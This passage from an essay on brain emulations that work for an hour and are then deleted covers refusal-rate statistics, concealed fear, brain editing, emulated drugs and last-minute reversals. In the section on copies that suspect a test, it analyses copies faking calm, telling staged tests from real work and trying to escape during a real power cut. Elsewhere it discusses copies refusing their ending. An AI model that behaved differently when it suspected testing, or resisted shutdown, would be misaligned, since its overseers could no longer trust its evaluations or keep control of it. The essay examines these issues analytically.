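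Even if all 3,000 copies end without refusing, the true refusal rate may not be zero. If it were 0.1%, the chance that none of the 3,000 refused would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the employer can therefore rule out only rates above about 0.1%. In a workforce of a billion spurs, a rate of 0.1% would mean about a million refusals.

When nothing has gone wrong in a large number of trials, dividing three by the number of trials quickly gives this limit. The first row below uses 36 trials to represent the few dozen copies that Caplan would run.

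| Trials without a refusal | Highest refusal rate not ruled out | Refusals among a billion spurs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8% | 80 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

The true rate could be far below these limits. But an employer that wanted to be confident of less than one refusal among a billion spurs would need 3 billion trials, so it would have to end more copies in testing than it planned to employ. At some point, dealing with a few refusals would be cheaper than more testing. A refusal may waste little more than the time the spur spends arguing, since the computer can stop it anyway.

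### One mind a billion times over

The calculation assumes the trials are independent, but all the copies start from the same state. In some ways, this makes the trials more informative than any experiment on people. When psychologists compare two groups, they can never be sure the groups started out the same. An employer could tell one set of copies at nine that they would "end" at ten, and tell another set that they would "stop". If the second set was calmer, the employer would know that the wording, or something that followed from it, had made the difference.

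For the same reason, 3,000 trials may provide much less information than testing 3,000 people would. If every copy received exactly the same input and the computers made no random errors, all the copies would live through the same hour and do the same thing at the end of it, so the employer would learn nothing more after the first trial. To avoid this, the employer would have to vary the task, the room, the news and the conversation. The trials would then show how one mind behaves in many circumstances, and the result would apply only to circumstances like those tested.

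Failures would also tend to happen together. A refusal rate of 0.1% could mean that one spur in a thousand refuses each day for its own reasons, or that no spur refuses for 999 days and all of them refuse on the thousandth, perhaps because of news that upsets them all. An employer could easily handle the first pattern, but the second would be a general strike. If the employer ran all its trials on a single day, it would have a 99.9% chance of missing the danger, however many it ran.

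The trigger might be a thought instead of an event. If one spur thinks of a persuasive objection to the forgetting view while drafting a report, other copies of the same person drafting similar reports may well think of it too. Those that do not could hear about it, because Hanson expects spurs to spend much of their time dealing with one another. Ending each spur after an hour limits how far the objection spreads, since it disappears with the spur unless someone passes it on or writes it down.

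An employer could use several templates so that the same thought would be less likely to upset all its workers. But each new template would need its own trials, and if only eight people are suitable, the employer may not be able to find several. It would also have to repeat the trials whenever a template learned something important. For example, a surgeon who was calm about ending in January might have fallen in love by June, and every spur made from the updated template would share that change.

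### A copy that suspects a test

Trials show how copies behave, but a frightened copy may have good reasons to hide its fear. For example, its original might earn a fortune if the employer chooses the original as a template. The copy still cares about the original, so it may smile, finish its work and say that it feels fine.

Hanson expects emulations to consent to sometimes being placed in simulations that they cannot tell from reality. They would suspect a test whenever something unusual happened, and be especially loyal. Shulman likewise proposed that staged situations could reveal whether copies are loyal. Such tests would measure compliance fairly if spurs could never tell a test from ordinary work, because they would then behave the same way in both. The results would be misleading if spurs could recognise an opportunity that no tester would have staged. For example, a spur that had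 behaved perfectly in every simulated power cut might try to escape during a real one if it could tell the difference.

Even a perfect test of compliance would not measure felt acceptance. Repeating the test would not help, because someone who can hide fear once can probably hide it every time. Suppose that among the 400 or so frightened people who passed the questionnaire, one in 20 could conceal their fear to the end. After the trials, the employer would have about 28 candidates who seemed calm, and 20 of them would be pretending. If it chose the candidates who made the best impression, it might be selecting for acting ability.

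Shulman also suggested observing the emulation's software directly. A copy has much less control over its midbrain than over its face and words. The employer could start two copies from the same state, give them the same work, and truthfully tell one that it will end at ten and the other that it will go on. At one minute to ten, the employer could compare their brain activity. If the copy about to end showed no more activity than its twin in the circuits that drive panic, or in the virtual heart and sweat glands, that would be better evidence of calm than anything it could say.

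A difference between the two would be harder to interpret. It might reflect dread, sadness, or just the concentration of someone trying to finish a sentence in time. As LeDoux warns about the amygdala, activity in a threat circuit is not the same as a conscious feeling of fear. But engineers could repeat the comparison thousands of times, changing one thing at a time, to learn which activity goes with which feelings, at least in copies with no reason to lie.

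## Could editing or emulated drugs remove the fear?

An employer that can observe a spur's brain activity can also change it, because whoever controls the computer can alter any number in the emulation, from the strength of a connection to the level of a hormone. If arguments, training and selection all fail to produce a calm spur, the employer could edit the emulation or imitate the effects of a drug.

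### Changing a brain nobody understands

Someone could be able to change any number in an emulation without knowing which ones to change to remove the fear. Similarly, someone who cannot read Hungarian can copy a Hungarian novel perfectly and change any letter in it, but would not know which letters to change to give it a happier ending.

The parts of the brain involved in fear also have other functions. An engineer could prevent panic by stopping the model's periaqueductal grey from firing, but this region also helps control breathing, pain and the voice, and damage to it has left people mute. The thought of ten o'clock is even harder to isolate, because it presumably involves cells all over the cortex that also take part in thoughts about lunch and deadlines.

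This is why Hanson assumes that engineers will manage only a limited set of tweaks, though he imagines 1,000 useful ones by the time wages have fallen close to the cost of hardware. He thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any major human capacity, and more likely to have weaker inclinations, for example towards art, sex or parenting. A weaker fear of death would fit this pattern. But he also expects the features that humans share with most mammals to last longest, including freezing and fleeing. On his assumptions, death anxiety should therefore be easier to reduce than panic, which would suit an employer whose spurs work in quiet offices, where little would trigger panic.

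Shulman pointed out that engineers could make progress without understanding the brain. They could alter the software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes, run the altered copies, and keep any change that helped. He expected most changes to leave the copies cognitively impaired or mentally ill. The experiments would be feasible only because experimenters could delete the failed copies and reuse the computers. He also warned that fierce competition could force firms to adopt changes that raised both output and the risk of insanity.

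Engineers could get further by trial and error if they changed whole types of cell rather than single neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If a computer ran an emulation at a thousand times human speed and tested the removal of one neuron per subjective hour, testing them all would take nearly 10,000 years, and losing one neuron would hardly ever make a difference. But biologists sort human brain cells into roughly 3,000 types. At the same rate, testing a change to each type would take three hours. Testing every pair of types would take about six months on one computer, or an afternoon on a thousand.

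Trial and error can therefore quickly find broad changes, such as making all cells of one type less excitable. It is much less likely to find a change that removes only the fear of a spur's ending, because there is no reason to think any cell type is involved only in that fear.

The employer could also check for side effects. If scores on a task vary between copies with a standard deviation of 10%, and a change lowers the average by 1%, the employer would need about 1,600 altered copies and 1,600 unaltered ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. That would take another three hours on one computer. A one-hour test would miss slow damage, such as a depression that develops over months, but spurs that last only an hour wouldn't be affected by it either, so some tweaks that would be ruinous for a person would be usable on them.

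Faster computers would shorten the search but would not reduce the harm to the copies used in it. Until the engineers find a change that works, every copy they delete still has the fear they are trying to remove, and many will also be confused or ill. If one change in 10,000 worked, the engineers would typically go through thousands of such copies first. An employer that wanted calm spurs for the spurs' own sake would have to decide whether that calm justified the harm.

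### What engineers have run so far

Nobody can test Hanson's assumption on a human emulation yet, but researchers have run models of much smaller brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes between a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate their style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. The distinction matters here because drugs change internal causes, and the diary model has no receptors for a sedative to act on.

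The fruit fly is the most complex animal for which researchers have a complete wiring map of an adult brain. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, published in September 2026, contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Seven electron microscopes took a year to produce the images for the map. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the result as the largest brain map to date.

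Maps of mammal brains cover only fragments. Researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with more than 524 million synapses, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than this piece, and a human brain is roughly 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. A map of one person's brain would therefore have to cover about half a million times as much tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers had identified about 16,000 cells in a comparable piece of human cortex and fully checked 104 of them. The Allen Institute thinks human brain emulation is likely a few decades away.

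In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned an earlier map of a female fly's brain into a working model of more than 125,000 neurons. Each model neuron is simple. Incoming signals raise or lower its voltage, the voltage leaks away over time, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. The team took most of the model's parameter values from earlier research and chose only one themselves, the strength of a single synapse.

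When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis to feed. This response depended on the wiring. Strong sugar signals activated the motor neuron in every run with the correct connections, but in only one of 100 runs after the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random.

The team then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and compared the results with the model's predictions. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and ten of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four of them also caused extension. The model was therefore 95% accurate, but always predicting no effect would have been 87% accurate, because most types do nothing to the proboscis. The model correctly identified ten of the 14 types that caused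 extension, which is more informative than its overall accuracy.

Shiu and colleagues also did on a small scale what Shulman proposed. They silenced 200 of the model's neurons one at a time and recorded which ones reduced the feeding signal. By the team's main criterion, the model identified three of the five neuron types that earlier experiments had shown to be necessary for feeding on sugar. An employer might not mind such errors, because it wants to change the emulation, not predict how a living brain would respond. But the team could use the firing of one well-studied motor neuron as a clear measure of success. No known neuron fires if and only if someone dreads death, so engineers editing a spur would first have to work out what to measure.

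In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a fly that follows taste cues to food, stops to groom when virtual dust lands on it, and then eats. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation and has called for agreed standards for such claims, the company's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fly. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that some neuroscientists accused the company of gross misrepresentation.

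Eon Systems' technical description supports the sceptics. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs, and the brain model only steers them. What the emulated fly sees has little influence on what it does. The emulation largely lacks hunger, hormones, learning and other changes in internal state. Real flies flee from a looming shadow, and in the brain model, activating neurons that detect looming also activates neurons that trigger escape. But the company had not yet connected this response to the body, so the nearest thing to fear in the emulated fly had no effect on its behaviour.

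Researchers are filling some of these gaps. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) extends the approach to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, without training the network. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) adds a form of learning, which is more relevant to fear because a lasting change of attitude requires learning.

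So far, Hanson's assumption looks right. Researchers used a wiring map to run much of a fly's feeding circuit, but they had to experiment on the model and on live flies to learn how the circuit worked, and they started from decades of research on how flies feed. However, the fly work also shows that such experiments become fast once a model is running. The limit Hanson assumes may therefore hold when the first human emulations start work and loosen soon afterwards.

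### Giving a drug to a program

In a living brain, a drug attaches to receptors, proteins on the surface of cells that normally respond to the brain's own chemicals. To imitate this without simulating the drug's molecules, engineers calculate how many receptors of each type the drug would occupy and change how those receptors behave in the emulated brain.

The share of receptors a drug occupies can be simple to calculate. It is C/(C + K), where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of the receptors. At three times K, for example, the drug occupies 75%. Madsen and colleagues scanned eight volunteers in 2019 after doses of psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, and found that it occupied up to 72% of their serotonin 2A receptors. Volunteers with more occupied receptors had more intense experiences.

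Next, the engineers have to specify what an occupied receptor does. Benzodiazepines such as diazepam (Valium) are a fairly simple case. A brain chemical called GABA opens channels that let chloride into a neuron, which makes the neuron less likely to fire. Diazepam makes the channels open more often when GABA is present. An engineer could imitate the drug by raising the rate of opening for an hour and then restoring the old value. The spur would feel the effect at once, wouldn't need a pill or a liver to break the drug down, and would have no hangover.

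Engineers could also be more selective than a chemist. The channels that respond to diazepam come in several versions, and around 2000, researchers bred mice in which one version at a time could not respond to the drug. When that version was alpha-1, diazepam still made the mice less anxious but no longer sedated them. It stopped calming them when the version was alpha-2. An engineer could apply the emulated drug to alpha-2 channels alone, or even only to those in the amygdala. Drug companies have tried something similar with people, but a Merck drug designed to calm without sedating made volunteers sleepy, which it had not done in animals.

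All this requires a model that represents the ion channels and where each version is found. Wiring maps lack this information because, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, electron microscopes show which neurons connect but very little about receptors and ion channels. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that a light microscope can show fine details, can preserve labels for particular proteins, so it might provide the missing information.

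The synapses in Shiu's fly model have strengths but no receptors, so an engineer could imitate diazepam only crudely, by strengthening every inhibitory connection. Even that would have no effect on the model at rest, because none of its neurons fire until someone activates them. The model also leaves out neuromodulators, the chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that adjust how whole circuits respond.

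Psilocybin requires a more detailed model. It acts mainly through the serotonin 2A receptor, as shown by the fact that a drug that blocks this receptor prevents most of the experience. But lisuride, a medicine for migraine and Parkinson's disease, activates the same receptor without causing hallucinations. The two drugs apparently trigger different reactions inside the cell, so a model in which the receptor was simply on or off would wrongly give them the same effect. To reproduce changes in a person that last for months, the model also needs rules for how connections between neurons grow and weaken after the drug has gone.

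Whether an employer could use drugs on spurs therefore depends on how much detail a working emulation needs. Hanson suspects that engineers can leave out most of a cell's chemistry. If he is right, emulations might arrive sooner but respond wrongly to drugs or not at all. If emulations need the chemistry, they will take longer to build but will already include most of what a drug needs to work.

Human emotions make the second possibility more likely, at least in part. In 1994, Hanson expected that brain models would go crazy or attempt suicide if they got details such as the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong. An emulation fit for work would have to get these details roughly right, including many of the receptors that drugs act on. Models trained to reproduce recordings of brain activity might not contain those receptors. A Stanford project plans to train a digital twin of the human brain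 on data that scientists will collect over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about its feasibility and usefulness. Such a model could predict a brain's ordinary responses very well and still not reliably predict its response to a drug that was absent from the training data.

### Psilocybin for people with cancer

If an emulated brain responded to drugs as a human brain does, researchers could use evidence from patients to choose which drugs to try. Psilocybin is the most promising candidate for a lasting change, because researchers have given it to people distressed about dying.

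In 2016, Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported a trial of psilocybin in 51 patients with life-threatening cancer and symptoms of anxiety or depression. Each patient had two sessions five weeks apart, one with a high dose (22 or 30 mg per 70 kg of body weight) and one with a dose too low to do much (1 or 3 mg per 70 kg), in random order. Five weeks after the first session, anxiety had fallen substantially in 76% of those who had started with the high dose, compared with 24% of those who had started with the low one. Patients also became less anxious about death. Six months after the second session, about 80% were still much less anxious or depressed than at the start.

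Stephen Ross and colleagues at New York University published a similar trial at the same time. They gave 29 cancer patients psychotherapy and either 0.3 mg of psilocybin per kilogram of body weight or niacin, a vitamin that makes the skin flush. After seven weeks, the groups swapped. Psilocybin quickly reduced anxiety, depression and hopelessness, and about 60% to 80% of patients still had a clinically significant benefit six and a half months later. The result for death anxiety was weaker, since scores on a death anxiety questionnaire did not clearly fall more after psilocybin than after niacin before the swap, when there was still a proper comparison group.

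Gabrielle Agin-Liebes and colleagues later followed up 15 of this trial's 16 surviving patients. After an average of four and a half years, their death anxiety was still lower than before treatment. But every patient had received psilocybin by then, so there was no untreated group to compare them with. Patients who have survived for years may also fear death less because they are in less danger.

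LSD, which also acts on the serotonin 2A receptor, showed a similar benefit for general anxiety in a trial by Friederike Holze and colleagues (2023). They gave 42 people with anxiety, about half of whom had a life-threatening illness, two doses of 200 micrograms or a placebo. After 16 weeks, anxiety had fallen by 16 points more in the LSD group, on a scale from 40 to 160. A 2024 Cochrane review by Schipper and colleagues found only six trials of psychedelics for people with life-threatening diseases, with 149 participants in all. The reviewers concluded that psychedelics may reduce anxiety and depression, but had little confidence in the size of the effect. Results for existential distress were mixed.

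Mary Sweeney and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,192 people, of whom 933 had had a near-death or similar experience without drugs and the rest had taken psilocybin, LSD, ayahuasca or DMT. About 90% of both groups said they were less afraid of death afterwards. But the survey included only people whose experience had changed how they thought about death. It therefore shows that when a psychedelic changes someone's attitude to death, they usually remember it as a change for the better, but not how often such changes happen.

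### How much of this is the drug?

Patients in these trials could usually tell what they had taken. Niacin causes flushing rather than six hours of visions, and the therapists in the room could see the difference too. Patients who had hoped for psilocybin and received niacin may have been disappointed, which would make psilocybin look better. Griffiths and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by giving everyone some psilocybin without telling patients or staff the exact doses. This probably helped, but a patient who lay on a couch all day and felt nothing would have guessed that the dose was low.

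The volunteers had agreed to take a psychedelic while seriously ill, and about half of those in the two 2016 trials had taken one before. People who dread losing control of their minds would have been less likely to sign up. Every patient also spent many hours with therapists, which may have helped by itself.

Larger trials of psilocybin for depression suggest that the early results overstated the benefit. In a 2022 trial of 233 people whose depression had resisted other treatments, 25 mg improved scores by 6.6 points more than 1 mg did, on a scale from 0 to 60. In a 2025 trial of 258 similar patients, the advantage over a placebo was 3.6 points. The two trials used different comparison groups, and depression is not the same as death anxiety, but the results for death anxiety would probably shrink in larger trials too.

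An employer of emulations could solve some of these problems by simulating the drug in only one of two identical copies, though each copy would still notice whether it was having visions. The employer could also give a copy the experience without some of the later changes in its connections, or the changes without the experience, which is impossible in people. If only the experience reduced the fear, the employer would know that the drug worked through what the copy thought and felt during the session.

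There are signs that psychedelics ease the fear of death by changing people's beliefs. In the 2016 trials, patients who had a stronger mystical experience, such as a sense of unity with everything, tended to improve more. Christopher Timmermann and colleagues (2021) surveyed people before and after psychedelic ceremonies and found that they moved away from the view that only the physical world exists. Some critics therefore suspect that psychedelics comfort dying people by giving them a false belief, such as that their consciousness will survive in some larger mind. The philosopher Chris Letheby replies that many people benefit without acquiring any supernatural belief, because the drug makes them less preoccupied with themselves.

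The answer determines what kind of calm a spur's employer would get. A copy that became less preoccupied with itself might more easily see its hour as a small part of a life that the original continues, which would be close to the felt acceptance that the forgetting view promises. A copy that came to believe in an immortal soul might be just as calm, but for a reason unrelated to the original. It might also decide that its soul was separate from the original's, which would contradict the forgetting view.

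### Changing the template once

To produce felt acceptance, an employer could give the template psilocybin and therapy, wait until the effects had settled, save the result, and make every later spur from it. At a thousand times human speed, a six-hour session would take 22 seconds and a five-week wait about 50 minutes. The spurs would start work with clear heads because the drug would have worn off, leaving only the new attitude.

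Copying would also let the employer put 100 copies of a template through a high-dose session, with different music and therapists, and keep the one that came out calmest. The other 99 would end, including any that had found the session terrifying. About a quarter of the patients in the Johns Hopkins trial had a spell of anxiety during their high-dose session.

The main difficulty is that the original still needs its fear. It has a long life ahead and can really die, for example if it runs out of money or someone destroys its hardware and backups. If the employer changes only the spurs, the original keeps its caution, but each spur differs from it in how it feels about life and death. The forgetting view depends on the two being nearly the same person, so each change that calms a spur also makes it slightly less true that the original carries on the spur's life. If the employer changes both,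 they still match, but the original may become careless. The ideal edit would remove only the fear of ending as a spur, but neither a drug nor a search through cell types is likely to be that precise.

Nobody knows whether losing some fear of death makes people worse at their jobs, because the cancer trials did not measure job performance. Stronger interventions are more worrying. Benedetto De Martino and colleagues (2010) offered SM and another woman without a working amygdala gambles with an equal chance of winning and losing. Most people refuse such a bet unless they could win considerably more than they could lose. The two women showed no such reluctance, though they still preferred larger prizes. A spur like them might be calm in its last five minutes, but few firms would want it to manage their investments.

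In the 1940s and 1950s, surgeons made lasting edits of this kind to tens of thousands of psychiatric patients by cutting connections to their frontal lobes. These lobotomies often made patients less distressed, but many also lost initiative and judgement. Unlike a surgeon, an engineer could reverse a failed edit by reloading the saved state, but would face the same trade-off if calm and initiative depended on the same connections.

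Ordinary antidepressants are a milder option. SSRIs raise serotonin levels and also treat anxiety, but they take weeks to work. The employer would have to give them to the template, keep the emulated drug running in each spur, and hope that it reduced death anxiety too. SSRIs can also dull motivation. Christelle Langley and colleagues (2023) gave 66 healthy volunteers either the SSRI escitalopram or a placebo for at least three weeks. Those on the drug responded less to rewards in a learning task, although their attention and memory did not suffer. The effect was modest, but a spur on the drug could care a little less about success for its whole working life.

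### Calming the spur while it works

An employer that could not change the template's attitude might run an emulated benzodiazepine in each spur from nine o'clock until ten. People who take benzodiazepines for months can become dependent on them and suffer anxiety, insomnia and even seizures when they stop. Spurs would avoid this, the drug's worst drawback for patients, because each would start from a template that had never taken it.

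The immediate effects would still last the whole hour. These drugs slow reactions and cause the drowsiness and forgetting seen with midazolam. A spur doesn't need memories that last until tomorrow, but it does need to remember at 9:40 what it read at 9:10. The drugs can also affect judgement. When Scott Lane and colleagues (2005) gave healthy adults alprazolam (Xanax) in a small laboratory experiment, higher doses made them choose risky options more often. If the drug cut a spur's output by 10%, an employer who used it to reduce each spur's fear would have to make about 11% more spurs to do the same work.

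If engineers could apply the drug to alpha-2 channels alone, they might avoid most of the drowsiness. The change in judgement might remain, because anxiety is partly how people notice that something may go wrong. A lawyer who feels uneasy about a clause, for example, reads it again.

Limiting the virtual heart rate would be a gentler measure. Some musicians take propranolol before auditions because it stops adrenaline from making their hearts race and their hands shake, and it leaves them fairly alert. An engineer could get much the same effect without changing the spur's brain by capping its virtual heart at 90 beats a minute. Since a pounding heart can itself cause anxiety, the cap might stop a spur's worry from growing into panic, though it would do little about the thought that started the worry.

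As with midazolam, a spur's calm on a benzodiazepine would not be felt acceptance, because the drug would make it calmer about everything, including a fire in the next room. To find out how the spur felt about ending, the employer could switch off the drug at 9:55. If the spur became frightened, the drug had been suppressing its fear.

### Sedation just before deletion

The cheapest option would be to let the spur work with a clear head and sedate it heavily after it handed in its report. The employer would lose no output, and impaired judgement would not harm a mind with no decisions left to make. If some spurs would otherwise spend their last minute in terror, sedation would be a kindness.

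But the spur would know about the sedation, and might dread it instead of the deletion. From its point of view, the last moment of clear thought would come at two minutes to ten rather than ten o'clock. Surgical patients are in a similar position as they wait for an anaesthetic, and a review by Abate and colleagues (2020) estimated that about 48% of them suffer from significant anxiety. Most of those patients expect to wake up. (Stopping a spur after it has fallen asleep naturally raises some of the same problems.)

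Sedation would also make it harder to learn whether spurs accept their endings. A heavily sedated spur cannot object, ask for more time or report that it has changed its mind. Suppose 1,000 spurs agree to the procedure and all of them end quietly an hour later. The employer's records would look the same whether none of them or 300 of them would have protested without the sedative.

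## Would a spur's calm collapse in its last moments?

A spur could sincerely agree at 9:00 to end at 10:00, then refuse at 9:55. It might have learned nothing new in between. The office and the arguments for the forgetting view would be the same, and the only change would be that the spur had less time left.

Economists call a switch of this kind a preference reversal. A common example is setting an alarm for six o'clock and switching it off when it rings. This matters for a spur because almost everything an employer could learn in advance comes from a calm moment, including the original's consent, its answers to a questionnaire and its opinion of Parfit. If calm people can't predict what they will want when a feared event is close, the employer can't learn much from any of this about what the spur will want in its last five minutes.

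A spur might also become terrified but still honour the agreement. We therefore need to know how often people back out as a feared event approaches, and how they feel if they go ahead.

### A worked example of a reversal

The numbers in this example are invented. A spur works an eight-hour day that ends at five o'clock. It values going through with its ending at 10, because the original needs the work done and the computer paid for. With t hours left, its dread is 30/(1 + t). The spur agrees to end whenever the benefit is greater than the dread.

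At nine in the morning, the dread is 30/9, or about 3.3, so the spur agrees easily. At three in the afternoon, with two hours left, the dread is 30/3, or 10, and the two sides balance. After that the spur refuses, and by five o'clock its dread has reached 30. The spur was sincere when it agreed at nine, because its dread was only about 3.3 then.

The table shows what happens if the dread is lower or rises less steeply.

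| Dread with t hours left | 8 hours left | 2 hours left | 30 minutes left | At the end | What the spur does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30/(1 + t) | 3.3 | 10 | 20 | 30 | Agrees, then refuses in the last 2 hours |
| 15/(1 + t) | 1.7 | 5 | 10 | 15 | Agrees, then refuses in the last 30 minutes |
| 9/(1 + t) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | Agrees throughout |
| 8/(1 + t/8) | 4 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 8 | Agrees throughout |
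| 30/(1 + t/8) | 15 | 24 | 28 | 30 | Refuses from the start |

Halving the dread only delays the refusal. To prevent a refusal, the employer has to keep the peak below 10. A flatter curve can keep it there even if the spur starts the day with slightly more dread, as the fourth row shows. But if the curve is flat and the peak is still 30, the spur refuses at nine in the morning. An employer might prefer that spur to one that changes its mind at three in the afternoon, because it refuses before anyone has relied on it.

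The table assumes that the benefit stays at 10 all day, which is generous. Much of what a spur gains by cooperating is the finished report. Once it has handed the report in, ending saves only computer time. If that saving is worth 4, even the spur with a dread of 9/(1 + t) will refuse when it finishes with less than 75 minutes to go.

Small changes near the balancing point can change whether many spurs refuse. Suppose peak dread averages 8 and varies between spurs with a standard deviation of 1. About 2% refuse if ending is worth 10 to them, and about 84% refuse if it is worth 7.

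If dread is 30/(1 + t), where t is the number of hours left, a one-hour spur would start at 15 and refuse at once. The original would have agreed calmly the evening before, when the ending was many hours away. The spur's reversal would then resemble the protest of the copy in Karnofsky's hotel room, which had been happy with the plan until it woke up.

The idea that dread rises more steeply than desire comes from the psychologist Neal Miller, who studied animals that were both drawn to a place and afraid of it. A doctoral thesis on parachutists by Fenz (1963), *The Effect of Conflict-Producing Stress on Sensory, Perceptual and Cognitive Functioning*, reviews the early tests. One experimenter measured how hard rats pulled towards food and away from shocks. As the rats got nearer, the pull away from the shocks grew more steeply than the pull towards food, and weaker shocks reduced it at every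 distance. Another experimenter gave rats ten seconds' warning of food with a light and of shock with a buzzer. Both reactions grew during the wait, but neither grew more steeply. The rats that heard the buzzer were closer to a spur's position, because they were waiting for something instead of walking towards it. So it is uncertain whether dread rises more steeply than desire as time runs out, which would be necessary for a reversal.

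### A predator in a maze

In 2007, Dean Mobbs and colleagues at University College London studied how people's brains respond as a threat comes closer. Fourteen healthy volunteers lay in a scanner and steered a triangle through an on-screen maze while a computer-controlled circle chased it. Before each chase, they learned whether capture would bring one electric shock or three. Each chase lasted 16 to 32 seconds, and the circle caught the triangle about two times in three.

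While the circle was far away, the volunteers had more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps people weigh options. As the circle closed in, activity shifted to the periaqueductal grey, the midbrain region whose stimulation has made patients feel they were dying. The team left the moments of the shocks out of the analysis, so the circle's approach, rather than the pain, produced the shift.

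The study had only 14 volunteers, so the details are uncertain, but the result fits decades of work on animals. It suggests that a spur might reason about its ending with one part of its brain an hour beforehand and react to it with another in the last minute. However, the volunteers had no decision to reverse, so the study doesn't show whether this change in brain activity is enough to make someone back out of an agreement. They could also see the predator coming and knew that it would hurt, whereas a spur sees a clock and expects no pain.

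Unlike a spur, the players had a chance of escaping, and they could improve it by steering well. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, a review, describes a follow-up experiment in which players made more steering errors when capture was imminent. They also reported the most panic at those moments, and the more panic they reported, the more active their periaqueductal grey was.

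The midbrain also responded more strongly when the volunteers faced three shocks, and in volunteers who said they dreaded capture more. One reading is that nearness amplifies a dread people already have. If so, a spur that sincerely thought of ten o'clock as forgetting would have little dread to amplify as the hour approached, far less than a spur that thought it had a one-in-ten chance of dying.

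### Volunteers who back out

Embarrassment is a convenient way to study how many people back out of something frightening, because researchers can ethically put people through it. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2012), in *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions*, offered 61 students $2 each to tell the class a funny story in five days' time. Of the 30 who answered in an ordinary mood, ten agreed. When the researchers asked again just before the performance, only four of the 30 were willing. Six of the ten volunteers had backed out, and nobody who had first declined had changed their mind.

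With only ten volunteers, the true rate of backing out could be anywhere from about a quarter to almost nine in ten. The researchers also left out another fifteen students who missed the second session. If any of them stayed away to avoid performing, the true rate was higher than it looked.

In a second experiment, Van Boven and colleagues asked students whether they would dance alone in front of the class for three minutes to James Brown's "Sex Machine", again for $2. Of the 52 students asked hypothetically, 17 said they would, but only two of the 61 given a real offer agreed. The average price students wanted for dancing was about $9 in the hypothetical group and about $33 in the real one.

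Van Boven and colleagues think that calm people can imagine being afraid but can't imagine how strongly the fear will affect what they do. To test this, they showed the other 31 students in the first experiment an 82-second clip from the horror film *The Shining* before asking about the funny story. Only two agreed to tell it, and neither was willing five days later. The clip seems to have reminded the students what fear is like, even though it had nothing to do with telling stories. In a further test, students who saw the film were also less willing to dance, though this difference could have been chance. The film hardly affected their willingness to type up interviews, so it probably hadn't just put them off doing favours.

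Exercise, which makes people less anxious and more confident, had the opposite effect. At a university gym, 12 of 24 people about to work out said they would dance in front of an audience for $5. Of another 24 who had just finished, 19 said they would.

People most overestimate their courage when they are happy and rested, which is a problem for an employer that saves its templates in that state and asks them then whether they will make spurs. The employer would get a more accurate answer if it asked after showing them a frightening film, though even that might not be enough. Among students who had watched a frightening or infuriating film, 12% predicted that they would dance, well above the 3% who agreed to do it.

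As Van Boven and colleagues point out, people have plenty of everyday experience of embarrassment, which one might expect to help them predict how they will behave. Someone who backs out of telling a funny story, for example, can learn from it. An original remembers none of its spurs' last minutes, so it could learn only by watching recordings of them, which it might prefer not to do.

We can't infer much about how often spurs would back out from how often students do. A spur might be less likely to back out because it would be breaking a promise to someone it cares about, whereas the students gave up $2 and let nobody down. But it might also be more likely to, because it would be facing its own end, whereas a student's bad joke is over in a minute.

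Whether to have anaesthesia during childbirth is a more serious choice. Jay Christensen-Szalanski (1984) asked a small group of pregnant women about it a month before they gave birth, at several stages of labour, and a month afterwards. They preferred to avoid anaesthesia before labour and in its early stages, but during active labour their preferences shifted sharply towards avoiding pain. A month after the birth, they again preferred to avoid anaesthesia.

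Christensen-Szalanski explained this with a curve like the one in the worked example, in which things matter more as they get closer. George Loewenstein, an economist who also worked on the embarrassment experiments, pointed out that the women should then have changed their minds as labour approached, but they generally did so only once they were in pain. Women who had given birth before changed their minds too, so remembering the pain did not prepare them for it.

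If Loewenstein is right, time alone is not enough to reverse a decision, and something also has to happen in the body. Nothing in a spur's body corresponds to a contraction. Its heart might race at the thought of ten o'clock, and the racing might frighten it further, but this might happen to only some spurs, whereas labour hurts nearly everyone. The childbirth study is therefore good evidence that strong feelings overturn sincere plans, but it does little to show that a spur will have such feelings.

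### Waiting to jump

A first parachute jump is more like an ending than a funny story is, because it involves a real risk of death and happens at a particular moment. Shortly after novice parachutists landed, Fenz asked them to recall 14 moments, from the week before the jump to the landing. For each moment, they rated how much they had looked forward to the jump and how much they had wanted to call it off.

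A week before the jump, they were much more eager than reluctant. As it approached, their eagerness fell and their reluctance grew, and by the time they boarded the aircraft, they were more reluctant than eager. Their reluctance kept rising until the signal to get ready, but they still jumped. Fenz had not expected this, and suggested that "psychological momentum" carried them, meaning that they had committed themselves and would have lost face by turning back.

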